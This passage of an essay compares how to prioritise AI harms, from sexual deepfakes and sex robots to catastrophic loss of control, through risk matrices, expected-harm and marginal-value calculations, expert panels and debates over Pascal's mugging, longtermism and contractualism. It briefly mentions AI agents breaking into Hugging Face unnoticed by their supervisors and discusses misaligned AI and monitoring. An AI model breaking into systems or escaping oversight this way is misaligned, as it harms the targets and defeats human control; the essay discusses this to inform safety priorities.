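The EPA's actual priorities, and the laws it enforced, were closer to the public's ranking than to its own experts'. People who wanted every environmental protection to pass a cost-benefit test later used the report against their opponents.

Allen thought global warming ranked low because its consequences were distant and hard to imagine, it had many causes and no obvious culprit, and few people had heard much about it. He expected concern to rise as people learned more. By March 1990, 48 per cent of Americans called climate change "very serious", according to *Comparing perceptions of risk*. Hazardous waste sites still led with 66 per cent, while radon, a radioactive gas that can build up in houses and cause lung cancer, reached only 17 per cent. The EPA Science Advisory Board had 39 scientists and other experts reassess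 the risks for EPA's *Reducing Risk* (1990), and their priorities included radon and climate change.

Experts can therefore be right about a distant danger that the public has barely noticed. But scientists studying global warming could already measure carbon dioxide in the air, while nobody can measure how close AI is to escaping human control. AI experts also disagree far more than climate scientists about the size of the risk.

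### What a count of deaths leaves out

The public had some good reasons to worry about chemical waste. EPA Journal explains that the experts deliberately ignored several things people care about, including whether a risk is voluntary and whether individuals can control it. The experts noted that chemical waste was a serious danger in some places, but that few people lived close enough to be affected. Those few hadn't chosen the risk, and someone else had profited from it. Their illnesses count the same as any others in a national total, but a person who cares about fairness may think society owes them more help. Fear also harms the people who feel it, even when the danger is small.

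The experts also measured the risk that remained under existing controls, so a problem could rank low because regulation was working. In that case, the low rank would be a bad reason to stop regulating it.

Consent, fairness and control also change the ranking of AI harms. Sexual deepfakes rarely kill anyone, but they violate consent by definition. Loss of control over AI would affect billions of people who never agreed to the risk, while a few companies collected most of the early profits. By these standards, both deserve more concern than their expected deaths alone would justify. Sex robots deserve less concern if any harm is limited to the buyer, who chose the product.

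The attention an event gets can also be a sign of danger. Slovic pointed out that an accident may alarm people far more than its death toll seems to justify because of what it reveals. The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 killed nobody outright, but it suggested that the operators didn't fully understand the reactor. The AI agents' break-in at Hugging Face likewise deserves attention because the people supervising the agents failed to notice it.

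Salience is a bias when a harm would get the same attention whatever the facts were. One way to check is to ask what discovery would make people lose interest. Interest in Grok's sexualised images should fall if it turned out that nearly everyone in them had consented. By contrast, publications kept running articles about the viral prediction on women and sex robots even after it had plainly failed by 2025.

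## How can harms of such different size and certainty be put on one scale?

The attention a harm gets is a poor guide to how much it matters, so people who set priorities need another way to compare harms. The simplest method uses only rough labels such as "unlikely" or "severe". More demanding methods require probabilities, a common unit of harm and an estimate of what the next million dollars would achieve.

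### Risk matrices

A risk matrix is a grid with likelihood on one axis and impact on the other. Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, proposed it as common ground for people arguing about whether extinction or everyday harm deserved more concern. Danaher is the legal scholar who favoured better sex robots over a ban.

They rated runaway AI that causes human extinction as unlikely but very high in impact. They rated bias and discrimination as extremely likely, with a lower impact. They thought the environmental effects of data centres were also very likely, with a medium or low impact compared with industries such as construction. They called these ratings hypothetical and said a proper analysis might rate the risks very differently.

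The grid lets people take one harm seriously without denying the other. Sætra and Danaher compare AI to a chemical company in which one executive worries about spills and another about the business's long-term survival. Sensible managers would plan for both. A company can tolerate a risk, treat it, transfer it to someone else (an insurer, for example) or terminate the activity that causes it, but society can't transfer the risk of extinction to anybody. Sætra and Danaher admit that some critics would refuse to fill in the grid because they see talk of extinction as a political tactic.

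Risk matrices are much worse at ranking harms than at listing them. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) showed that a typical matrix may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10 per cent of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. Very different risks often fall in the same box. "Low likelihood" could cover both a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe and a 0.01 per cent chance, although the first is 500 times as likely.

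A matrix can also put two risks in the wrong order. Suppose it divides likelihood into "low" and "high" at 50 per cent, and damage at 50 units out of 100. A harm with a 45 per cent chance of causing 45 units of damage is low on both scales, so it gets the bottom rating. A harm with a 5 per cent chance of causing 60 units is high on damage, so it gets a middle rating. But the expected harm is about 20 units in the first case and 3 in the second. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) describes a similar reversal involving fuel leaks and a US military safety standard.

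Cox found that when the likelier harms tend to be the smaller ones, a risk matrix can do worse than ranking at random. AI harms seem to follow roughly that pattern, which makes the matrix least reliable for the comparison Sætra and Danaher had in mind. The matrix can still help a committee check that it hasn't forgotten anything.

### Expected harm and a common unit

Expected harm is calculated by multiplying a harm's probability by its size, rather than sorting it into broad categories, but comparing two harms this way requires measuring both in the same unit. Counting deaths won't work for sexual deepfakes, which rarely kill anyone. Economists often use money, and health researchers use years of healthy life.

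One way is to value each harm in money, as the economist Jones (2025) did in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* US government agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million. At that rate, removing a 1 per cent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than the average American produces in a year. In his baseline case, Jones assumed a 1 per cent chance that AI causes human extinction over the next decade or so, and he counted only people already alive. The best level of spending on reducing the risk was then 15.8 per cent of GDP a year.

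That enormous figure depends on two further assumptions. Jones supposed that unlimited spending could remove half of the risk, and that spending one whole year's GDP would remove half of that half. He then gave a simple approximate test of whether any spending is worthwhile. It multiplies three numbers:

- the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would remove (0.5);
- the number of years available (10);
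- the value of the lives that the removable risk threatens, measured in years of income per person (0.6).

The product is 3, and spending is worthwhile whenever the product is above 1. If spending could remove only a tenth of the risk instead of half, the last number would fall to 0.12 and the product to 0.6. It would then be best to spend nothing, even though the expected harm from AI would be the same.

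Jones ran 10 million simulations with different inputs. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP a year, but it was zero in 33.1 per cent of the runs. He drew the inputs from wide ranges because nobody has good evidence on how well such spending works, so these percentages shouldn't be read as probabilities. None of the runs allowed for spending that makes the risk worse, which is a serious omission.

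### Marginal value

Jones's test is really about marginal value. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, written for people choosing a career, splits marginal value into scale, tractability (which it calls "solvability") and neglectedness:

**Good done ÷ extra dollar = (good done ÷ % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)**

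The intermediate units cancel, leaving good done per dollar. Neglectedness here means the percentage by which one extra dollar would increase the resources already going to the problem, which is narrower than its everyday meaning. Only scale accounts for the size of the problem.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a problem costs a million life-years and that $100 million already goes towards solving it.

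| Factor | Illustrative value |
|---|---|
| Scale | 10,000 life-years for each 1% of the problem solved |
| Tractability | 0.1% of the problem solved for each 1% increase in resources |
| Neglectedness | 1% increase in resources for each extra $1 million |
| Marginal value | 10,000 × 0.1 × 1 = 1,000 life-years for each extra $1 million |

The three factors are useful only when nobody has measured what an extra million dollars achieves, as is the case for most research and political campaigning.

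Tractability is usually the hardest factor to estimate, because it is about the future. 80,000 Hours once scored it on a qualitative scale. *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* explains that tractability now means the share of the problem that doubling resources would solve. That share might be 10 to 100 per cent where progress is easy and 1 per cent where it is slow.

The result also depends on how broadly people define each problem. 80,000 Hours points out that "combating malaria" will look more pressing than "global health", because malaria is an especially promising part of it. Comparing "removing deepfakes of schoolchildren" with "all AI safety" could likewise make sexual deepfakes look more pressing, while comparing "all online abuse" with one promising safety technique could make them look less pressing.

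Neglecting a problem is sometimes reasonable. Few people work on reducing the harm from sex robots, but if the robots do little harm, there may be little to fix.

80,000 Hours turns the three factors into scores in which two extra points mean ten times the effect. It is reasonably confident in a ranking only when two problems differ by at least four points, or a factor of 100. Some of its scores imply that working on one problem is 10,000 times more effective than working on another, but it doesn't believe the real differences are that large.

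### Panels that weigh harms together

Someone still has to decide how many cases of humiliation are as bad as one death. The Environmental Protection Agency's experts avoided such decisions in 1987 by keeping their four rankings separate. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University later developed a method for making them openly. *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (I)* (Florig, Morgan and colleagues, 2001) presents the method as a way to involve the public in setting priorities.

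The organisers first decide which risks to compare and which features matter, such as deaths, illness, environmental damage and how well scientists understand the risk. They describe the same features of every risk on a summary sheet, so that no risk is described more vividly than another. Participants study the sheets and rank the risks, judging each one as a whole. They also say how much each feature matters to them, and the organisers calculate the ranking that these weights imply. Participants can compare the two rankings, discuss them as a group and change their minds.

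In *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (II)* (2001), Morgan, DeKay and colleagues tried this with 218 risk managers, who ranked the health and safety risks to students at a fictitious middle school. The two kinds of ranking agreed reasonably well, for both individuals and groups. This suggests that people have a fairly stable idea of what makes a risk serious, though that idea could be mistaken.

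Years before Covid-19, a group of Americans used the method to rank ten threats to the United States, putting pandemic flu first and cyberattacks last. They disagreed most about terrorist nuclear attacks and industrial chemical accidents, which are hard to judge because the consequences could be very large and the likelihood is uncertain. *Examining the Effectiveness of Risk Elicitations* compared rankings made with the method to a nationally representative survey and found that the deliberated rankings were better informed and showed less sign of bias.

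A close equivalent for AI is a Delphi study, in which experts give anonymous ratings, read one another's reasons and revise their answers. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in up to three rounds in late 2025. The experts rated 24 risks on a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). Assuming no new safeguards, they gave 18 of the risks at least a 10 per cent chance of reaching the catastrophic level by 2030.

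"Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy and privacy. At the $10 million per life that US agencies use, a million deaths would equal a $10 trillion loss, a hundred times the financial threshold. The scale also gives just over a million deaths the same rating as human extinction, because "catastrophic" is its top level.

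Averaging the scores can also hide large differences in expected harm. A harm that is certain to kill 50 people scores 3. A harm with an even chance of killing nobody or two million people also averages 3, although its expected death toll is a million. Saeri and colleagues reduce this problem by reporting the chance of a catastrophe separately from the average.

The study is little help with sex robots or deepfakes. The definitions in MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* put sexual imagery under fraud, scams and targeted manipulation, and inappropriate relationships with AI under overreliance. There is no category for sex robots. Overreliance came eighth when the experts chose the three risks that concerned them most, but 20th for severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that salience may explain the gap, or that the experts cared about something the scale didn't capture.

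Neither kind of panel directly shows a funder where to spend money. *Augmenting the Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks* points out that a rank order doesn't show how large the risks are, in relative or absolute terms. The top-ranked harm could be twice as bad as the next one or a million times as bad. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask how much it would cost to reduce each risk. Their experts did expect "pragmatic" safeguards to cut the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI by about 8 percentage points, to 9 per cent, but different experts may have imagined quite different safeguards.

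### A worked example

Suppose a funder must choose between two programmes that cost the same. Programme A prevents sexual deepfakes, and Programme B tries to prevent an AI catastrophe that would kill everyone. All the inputs are illustrative.

- Programme A prevents 100,000 cases, each of which would have cost the victim 0.05 life-years of wellbeing, or about 18 days. It saves 100,000 × 0.05 = 5,000 life-years.
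- The catastrophe would cost 8 billion people 40 years each, or 3.2 × 10¹¹ life-years.
- Programme B matches A if it lowers the probability of the catastrophe by 5,000 ÷ (3.2 × 10¹¹), which is about 1.6 × 10⁻⁸, or one in 64 million.

That last number doesn't depend on how likely the catastrophe is. The starting probability affects only what share of the risk Programme B has to remove. The table uses two probabilities within the range of published estimates, and also shows the result if each deepfake does much more harm.

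| Chance of catastrophe | Cost of each deepfake case | Share of the risk B must remove to match A |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 life-years | One part in 3.2 million |
| 0.01% | 0.05 life-years | One part in 6,400 |
| 5% | 1 life-year | One part in 160,000 |
| 0.01% | 1 life-year | One part in 320 |

Even in the last row, which is the most favourable to Programme A, B has to remove only about 0.3 per cent of the risk. The calculation leaves out future generations, and including them would lower that percentage further. It also assumes that small harms to many people add up and that a tiny chance of a vast loss counts in full, which some philosophers reject.

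If Programme B lowers the risk at all, it will probably come out ahead. But it might raise the risk. Safety research could make AI systems more useful and so encourage companies to release them sooner, or a rule could slow careful companies while careless ones catch up.

Suppose B would change the probability of catastrophe by one in a million, but nobody is sure in which direction. It would then save or lose 320,000 life-years in expectation. If the chance that it helps is 60 per cent, its expected benefit is 0.6 × 320,000 − 0.4 × 320,000 = 64,000 life-years, far more than A's. If the chance is 49 per cent, B loses 6,400 life-years in expectation. The two programmes have the same expected benefit when the chance that B helps is about 50.8 per cent.

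The ranking therefore depends on whether B is slightly more likely to help than to harm, and hardly at all on whether the risk of catastrophe is 5 per cent or 0.01 per cent. Nobody can directly measure a one-in-a-million change in the probability of extinction, but researchers can test parts of a programme. For example, they could check whether a new monitoring system would have noticed the AI agents that broke into Hugging Face. A programme that passes such tests has a much better claim to the money than one whose supporters only assert that it must lower the risk by at least one in 64 million.

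Programme A's benefits are uncertain too. Some of the people it stops might use another app to make the same images, so it might save 1,000 life-years instead of 5,000. But the funder can find out by counting cases, and the programme is unlikely to do more harm than good.

### Adding a ban on sex robots

We don't even know whether a ban on sex robots would prevent sexual assaults or cause them. Suppose a ban stops 10,000 people from buying a robot, and that owning one would have changed each buyer's chance of committing a sexual assault by one in 1,000. The ban would prevent ten assaults if robots incite aggression, but cause ten if they substitute for it. We can't tell from the surveys of doll owners which is right, or whether there is any effect.

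If each assault took ten life-years of wellbeing from the victim, the ban would save or lose 100 life-years. Buyers would also lose any pleasure or company the robots would have given them. If the ban is equally likely to save or lose those 100 life-years, its expected effect on assaults is zero and only the buyers' loss remains. With these inputs, the ban ranks below Programme A whichever theory is correct.

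That could change if sales grew. With a million buyers, the same assumptions give a gain or loss of 10,000 life-years, twice what Programme A saves. It would then be well worth funding research to find out which theory is right.

### Why a ranking is not an allocation

Even if the funder decides that catastrophic risk deserves more weight than present harms, it shouldn't necessarily get all the money, because the best projects usually get funded first and later ones achieve less.

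80,000 Hours thinks returns most likely diminish logarithmically, which means each doubling of spending does the same amount of good. Going from $1 million to $2 million would help as much as going from $50 million to $100 million. This is more a convenient assumption than an established fact, and 80,000 Hours accepts that returns might even increase at very small scales.

Now suppose that doubling the spending on catastrophic risk does nine times as much good as doubling the spending on present harms. If a budget of $100 million is the only money available, with *x* million going to catastrophic risk and *y* million to present harms, the total good is

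9 ln(*x*) + 1 ln(*y*), where *x* + *y* = 100.

If a funder spends *x* million on catastrophic risk and *y* million on present harms, the next million does good at a rate of 9/*x* on the first and 1/*y* on the second. If these rates differ, the funder can do more good by moving money to the cause with the higher rate. The rates are equal when *x* is nine times *y*, so the best split is 90% for catastrophic risk and 10% for present harms.

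A split of 99 to 1 would be a mistake, even though catastrophic risk has the higher weight. Moving another million from catastrophic risk to present harms would lose about 0.09 units of good from the first and gain about 0.69 from the second.

The weights 9 and 1 combine scale with tractability, and dividing by *x* or *y* accounts for neglectedness. According to Saeri and colleagues, the international risk-management standard ISO 31000 advises allocating effort in proportion to expected harm. With logarithmic returns, this is best only if the harms are equally tractable, meaning that doubling the effort would remove the same share of each.

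All the money should go to one side when the last dollar spent there would still do at least as much good as the first dollar spent on the other. This never happens in the formula above, because the logarithm makes the first dollar spent on an empty field infinitely valuable. In practice it can happen for several reasons:

- Other funders may already cover the lower-weighted side. If they spend $50 million on each side, a new funder should give everything to catastrophic risk until it has given $400 million, which brings the total split to 450 and 50.
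- Returns may not diminish over the range of the budget, so that every dollar on the better side does as much good as the one before.
- The best project may need the whole budget to work at all, like a laboratory that is useless half-built.
- The other side may have nothing useful to fund, or only projects that are as likely to do harm as good.

Small donors are therefore often right to give everything to one cause, even when society should support several. 80,000 Hours similarly advises large groups to spread across several problems, with each person working where they have the greatest advantage over the others.

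Diminishing returns justify giving the smaller cause some money, but very little if the weights are far apart. With weights of 1,000 to 1, the same formula gives present harms about 0.1 per cent of the money. Doubt about the weights can justify a larger share. Someone who thinks 9 to 1 and 1 to 9 are equally likely should average the weights, which gives 5 to 5 and an even split.

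## Should a small chance of catastrophe outweigh a certain, smaller harm?

In the worked example, a programme against AI catastrophe did as much good as preventing 100,000 sexual deepfakes if it lowered the probability of extinction by one in 64 million. That result depends on multiplying the probability of a harm by its size, however small the probability, and on adding up losses across billions of people. Philosophers dispute both steps. Some of their objections would make the certain harm more urgent than the catastrophe. Others change only how to divide additional money or effort between the two, and some change neither the ranking nor the division.

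### Pascal's mugging

Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal’s mugging*, imagined a mugger who has forgotten his gun and asks the mathematician Blaise Pascal for his wallet anyway. Pascal wants as much expected happiness as possible and thinks two happy days are exactly twice as good as one. The mugger claims to have magic powers and offers to repay him in extra days of happy life:

- The ten livres in the wallet are worth one happy day to Pascal.
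- Pascal thinks there is a one in 10 quadrillion (10⁻¹⁶) chance that the mugger has these powers and will keep his promise.
- The mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion (10¹⁸) happy days.
- Pascal's expected gain is therefore 10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁸ = 100 days, at a cost of one.

Pascal can't find a mistake in the mugger's argument, so he hands over his wallet. A lower estimate of the chance that the mugger would keep his promise wouldn't have helped, because the mugger could have promised more. The problem doesn't depend on infinite values either, since every number in the offer is finite.

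Philosophers call Pascal's policy "fanaticism". Wilkinson (2020), in *In defense of fanaticism*, defines it as the claim that any chance above zero of a good outcome, however small, is better than a modest good for certain, provided the outcome is good enough. In his example, a donor with $2,000 can either save one person from malaria or fund research that might one day create infinitely many blissful lives. Even if the research had a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of success, a fanatic would fund it and let the person die.

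### The price of ignoring tiny probabilities

Wilkinson finds this conclusion counterintuitive too, but thinks the alternatives are worse. His simplest argument starts with a 99.9999 per cent chance of saving ten billion lives, which seems better than saving one life for certain. It also seems worth lowering the probability slightly, by multiplying it by 0.999999 again, to save vastly more lives. After about 23 million such trades, the chance of saving anybody is below one in ten billion. If every trade was an improvement, the final gamble must be better than saving one life for certain.

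Anyone who wants to stop along the way has to reject one of the trades, however many lives it adds. Wilkinson admits that some people could live with that. But he shows that they must also accept at least one of two odd results:

- Their choice between a gamble and a sure thing can flip when every outcome is multiplied by the same number, even though each life is worth as much as any other.
- At some point, a minute difference in probability matters more than any difference in what is at stake. A chance of saving ten billion lives could be no better than a chance of curing one headache, if the cure were very slightly more likely.

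Wilkinson's strangest argument starts from our ignorance of the past. Nobody knows exactly how good life was in the ancient Indus Valley, so nobody knows the total value of everything that has ever happened. He shows that the right kind of uncertainty about the past can make a long shot more likely than a sure thing to reach any given total. Even people who reject fanaticism should then prefer the long shot. Yet they know that if years of excavation revealed the truth, they would switch to the sure thing, whatever they found. He defends a related argument against two critics in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*.

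The main alternative to fanaticism is to treat very small probabilities as zero. The 18th-century naturalist Buffon drew the line at about one in 10,000, and the philosopher Bradley Monton at about one in two quadrillion. Monton argues that maximising expected value works over many repeated gambles, but people don't live long enough to see such unlikely gambles succeed. Wilkinson replies that countless people make moral choices, so some of their long shots may succeed. Nicholas Smith argues that nobody can calculate probabilities with perfect precision, so a rule that lets people ignore outcomes with zero probability must also let them ignore outcomes with probabilities close to zero. Wilkinson objects that, by this reasoning, the new cut-off would need some leeway too, and so would the next, until people could ignore every outcome.

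Many economists instead cap the value an outcome can have. This defeats the mugger's argument, because nothing he promises can be worth more than the cap. But if a disaster is already bad enough to approach the cap, another billion deaths would hardly affect the calculation.

Other responses are less drastic. In Jeffrey Russell's *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (2022), a friend advises Pascal to allow for mistakes in his own calculations. According to a summary of *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Christian Tarsney defends a middle position, that a reasonable person may take the long shot but doesn't have to.

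Every option leads to some strange results. Wilkinson also points out that intuitions about small probabilities are unreliable. In one experiment, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophic loss. That shows people are wrong to ignore a 1 per cent chance, but it is weak evidence about a chance of one in 10 quadrillion.

### Are the probabilities for AI that small?

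The table compares estimates of AI risk with the probabilities in these arguments.

| Probability | Size |
|---|---|
| Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI, median AI researcher | 1 in 20 in the 2022 survey, 1 in 10 in the December 2024 survey |
| Extinction from AI by 2100, median superforecaster | About 1 in 260 |
| Buffon's threshold for ignoring a probability | About 1 in 10,000 |
| Reduction in risk that matched 100,000 deepfakes | 1 in 64 million |
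| Monton's threshold | About 1 in 2 quadrillion |
| Pascal's mugger keeping his promise | 1 in 10 quadrillion |

Even the superforecasters' estimate is about 38 trillion times higher than Pascal's one in 10 quadrillion. Yann LeCun's figure of less than 0.01 per cent could fall below Buffon's threshold, but nothing suggests he meant a probability anywhere near as low as Pascal's. The risk itself is therefore not a case of Pascal's mugging.

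The efforts of one person or programme can reduce a risk by only a small fraction. Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* sets the Pascal's mugging story in a pub, where the mugger asks for a pint. His argument relies on the minute chance that an everyday act will affect humanity's long-term future, so he doesn't need to claim magical powers.

The EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *Pascal's mugging* compares work on such risks to voting. Andrew Gelman, Nate Silver and Aaron Edlin estimated that an average American voter had about a one in 60 million chance of deciding the 2008 presidential election, almost the same as the figure in the worked example. Few people would call voting fanatical. Votes together decide the election, so it would be a mistake to ignore each one because its chance of being decisive is small. If 1,000 safety programmes each lowered the risk of catastrophe by one in 100,000,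 Buffon would ignore every one of them, though together they would lower it by one percentage point. The comparison is too favourable to safety work, because officials count every vote, while some safety programmes may achieve nothing or make things worse.

Fanaticism therefore doesn't change the ranking if we use the published estimates, unless someone applies a probability threshold as high as Buffon's to each programme separately. It matters much more when the case for a programme depends on an astronomical number of future lives.

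### A low bar for taking a risk seriously

In 2023 the journal *Nature* published an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) accused *Nature*'s editors of neglecting the basic safety principle that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. So people who want to dismiss the risk carry a heavier burden of proof than people who want to examine it.

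Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. Engineers at the company that supplied its booster rockets had warned that cold weather could make the rubber seals fail. NASA officials objected to delaying the launch, and the company's managers overruled the engineers. NASA's managers said they aimed for a one in 100,000 risk of disaster, while NASA's own engineers thought the real risk was about one in 100.

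One possible objection is that nobody has reliable probabilities for an AI catastrophe. Price replies that people managing risks often have to rely on experts' rough judgements, as they did with the shuttle, which had no large trials either. He accepts that his principle could lead to Pascal's mugging if people applied it to every wild claim, but says the probabilities experts give for an AI catastrophe are far from tiny.

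Price's proposed limit on acceptable risk is less convincing. Commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights, and he offers this rate as a very crude upper limit for AI that threatens the whole species. A one in 10 million chance of killing eight billion people has an expected toll of 800 deaths. About 41,000 people die on American roads each year, so this limit is much stricter than what society accepts for driving. Price could answer that extinction would also end humanity's future, but then the limit depends on how much weight we give future people.

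A false alarm can also do harm. Researchers have used AI to discover two antibiotics, halicin and abaucin, and a needless ban might prevent similar discoveries. The low bar is therefore a much better argument for investigating a risk, which costs fairly little, than for banning a technology. It justifies some spending on catastrophic risk but doesn't put that risk above present harms. Price wants the same community to work on both.

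### Do people who may never exist count?

The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill defend strong longtermism, the view that the most important feature of our actions today is their effect on the far future. One common argument for it is that a huge number of people could live in the future, their lives will probably be good, and a future with more good lives is better, other things being equal. On this argument, extinction would be an overwhelming loss even if it killed nobody now alive.

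Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate was 10²⁴ future lives. If each lasted 70 years, the catastrophe programme in the worked example would match preventing 100,000 deepfakes by lowering the risk of extinction by about one in 10²². That probability is about a million times smaller than the one Pascal gave his mugger, so counting everyone who might ever live brings back the problem of fanaticism. According to a summary of Wilkinson's paper, Greaves and MacAskill consider fanaticism one of the strongest objections to their view.

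People with person-affecting views reject the claim that more good lives make the future better. They think that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody, and that nobody suffers from never being conceived. In *AI and the falling sky*, the bioethicists Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024) similarly write that people who never exist because AI has wiped out humanity "are not wronged by never having existed". Greaves and MacAskill could agree and still think the world would be worse without those people.

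Person-affecting views face a difficulty that Derek Parfit called the non-identity problem. Suppose a government uses up natural resources and leaves people 200 years later with hard lives that are still worth living. The policy also changes who meets whom and when they have children, so the people alive then would never have existed under a different policy. The policy hasn't made any of them worse off, yet most of us would say the government did something wrong. It is also hard to explain on these views why a possible person's misery is a reason not to create them if their happiness is no reason to create them.

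The dispute over duties to possible people makes little difference to how extinction and deepfakes rank. Extinction within our lifetimes would kill about eight billion existing people, which is worse than the harm from deepfakes even if we have no duties to possible people. The dispute can change how a catastrophe that kills everybody ranks against one that leaves survivors. Otherwise it mainly affects marginal decisions, such as whether to build underground refuges from which a few survivors could restart civilisation.

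### The case from ordinary cost-benefit analysis

Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley show in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that much of the case for preventing catastrophe holds even without counting future people. They consider nuclear wars, pandemics and AI disasters that would kill at least five billion people. They use risk estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, including 10 per cent for AI over the next century, and conclude that an average American has about a 1 per cent chance of dying in such a catastrophe within a decade. That is roughly ten times their risk of dying in a car accident.

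Shulman and Thornley then apply the test that American agencies use for road safety or pollution:

1. A package of measures costs less than $400 billion over ten years and lowers the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points.
2. Since a catastrophe would kill at least five of the world's nine billion people, this saves about 181,500 American lives in expectation.
3. At $7 million per life, the lowest value in the US Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
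4. If the benefit arrives only after ten years, and the government discounts it by 7 per cent a year, it is worth $646 billion today.

The package's benefits exceed its costs by $246 billion, and about 80 per cent of the benefit goes to Americans already alive. Under assumptions that Shulman and Thornley consider more realistic, the benefits are over 20 times the costs.

The weakest step is the figure of 0.1 percentage points, which they defend only as a low threshold that the package would plausibly meet. Little of the money, up to $10 billion, is for AI safety and governance. Most of the rest goes on preventing pandemics, so the package could be justified even if its AI measures were useless. To justify $10 billion at the same rate, the AI work alone would have to lower the risk of catastrophe by about one in 65,000. If Ord's estimate is right, that is roughly 0.15 per cent of the AI risk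 over the decade. This is a modest requirement, but nobody has shown that the work meets it.

Shulman and Thornley advise governments against a policy based on strong longtermism. Voters would reject such a policy, which could in principle justify cutting pensions, medical care and parks to achieve tiny reductions in risk. They also think the extra spending would achieve little, because each safety measure leaves less risk for the next one to remove. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that an engineered virus spreads widely and a 10 per cent chance that such an outbreak would permanently ruin humanity's prospects, for a total risk of 1 per cent. Halving either chance lowers the total risk by 0.5 percentage points, but then halving the other lowers it by only 0.25.

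The ranking therefore doesn't depend on future people. But under cost-benefit analysis, a government should stop spending on preventing catastrophes once the next measure costs more than it is worth. It can also fund work against deepfakes if that work passes the same test.

### Can small risks to many outweigh one strong claim?

All these calculations add up benefits to different people. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon described a technician trapped in a television station's transmitter room and receiving painful electric shocks. Rescuing him immediately would interrupt a World Cup match for millions of viewers. Most people think the station should rescue him right away however many people are watching, even if their disappointment would add up to more than his pain.

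Scanlon's explanation is contractualism, the theory that we should follow principles nobody could reasonably reject. Under this theory, we find those principles by comparing one person's complaint with another's instead of comparing totals. The technician has a much stronger complaint than any single viewer.

This is harder to apply to risks. Johann Frick, another philosopher, defends judging complaints in advance, so that a one in a million chance of death gives someone only a weak complaint. Suppose a programme lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million. A person with 40 years left to live gains a millionth of 40 years, or 21 minutes. A woman whose classmate is about to publish a deepfake of her stands to lose about 18 days of wellbeing, at the rate in the worked example. Her complaint is stronger than that of any one of the eight billion people facing extinction, so she should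 get help first.

The result changes if nobody knows who the victims will be. If the 100,000 deepfakes would be spread at random over 100 million women, preventing them gives each woman a one in 1,000 chance of avoiding the loss. That chance is worth about 26 minutes, which is close to the 21 minutes. A programme that lowered the risk of extinction by one in 100,000 would be worth much more, at three and a half hours per person.

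Some contractualists judge complaints by what actually happens to people. On this view, a person killed in a catastrophe loses 40 years of life and so has a much stronger complaint than the victim of a deepfake. But if every possible death counted in full, driving and air travel would be hard to justify, since both are sure to kill somebody.

Contractualism can change the ranking when an identified person needs help and the alternative is a very small reduction in everyone's risk. It is much less favourable to deepfake victims when their harm is compared with the whole risk, because removing a 5 per cent chance of extinction would be worth two years of life to someone with 40 years left.

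Jecker and colleagues find a similar limit on adding up benefits in African ethics of solidarity, under which it may be wrong to sacrifice one member of a community to help many. They suggest this ethic could permit some partiality towards people alive now, but they cite a philosopher who says African thought tends to treat past, present and future generations as one community. That would give future people a stronger claim than person-affecting views do.

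### Does injustice have a special claim?

Jecker and colleagues' main complaint is about fairness. They worry that maximising total good could justify sacrificing the rights of people alive today to prevent a predicted extinction. Biased algorithms already harm people whom society has long treated unfairly, but these harms look trivial beside the end of humanity. In a shorter piece, *Beyond the robot apocalypse*, they write that "ethics is about more than doing the math" and that the priority should be ensuring that people living now can lead at least minimally good lives. They also question whose interests longtermism serves.

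Their argument is strongest as a limit on what people may do to others. A company can't make up for publishing sexual deepfakes by donating the profits to AI safety, however many lives the donation might save. The victim would have a claim against the company even if she suffered little, because it wronged her.

It is less clear that she has a similar claim against a charity that had nothing to do with the image. If the charity spends its money on preventing a catastrophe, it fails to help her but doesn't violate her rights. A government, however, owes its citizens the protection of the law and can't withdraw it whenever it finds a better use for the money.

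A catastrophe that billions of people never agreed to risk would also be an injustice, and it would kill the disadvantaged along with everyone else. Justice therefore doesn't always favour dealing with present harms first. It would change the ranking only if claims of justice had absolute priority and applied only to present harms. Jecker and colleagues don't go that far, since they want people to take extinction seriously alongside other problems. Their argument mostly affects how far one harm outranks the other, by setting a minimum of protection for people who are being wronged now.

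They also argue that it would be inconsistent to halt AI because of the risk of extinction while doing little about nuclear weapons, climate change or drug-resistant infections, which they assume are at least as likely to threaten humanity. Ord disagrees about nuclear weapons. He puts the chance of a nuclear war permanently ruining humanity's prospects this century at about 0.1 per cent, a hundredth of his figure for AI. Both figures are personal judgements, but anyone who shares them has a reason to spend more on reducing the risk from AI than the risk from nuclear war.

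### When nobody knows the long-run effects

In the worked example, a programme that might raise or lower the risk of extinction by one in a million was better than preventing deepfakes if its chance of lowering the risk was above about 50.8 per cent. A funder may be unable to estimate that chance so precisely. If the evidence supports anything from 40 to 60 per cent, the programme's expected effect ranges from a loss of 64,000 life-years to a gain of 64,000, compared with a reliable gain of 5,000 from preventing deepfakes.

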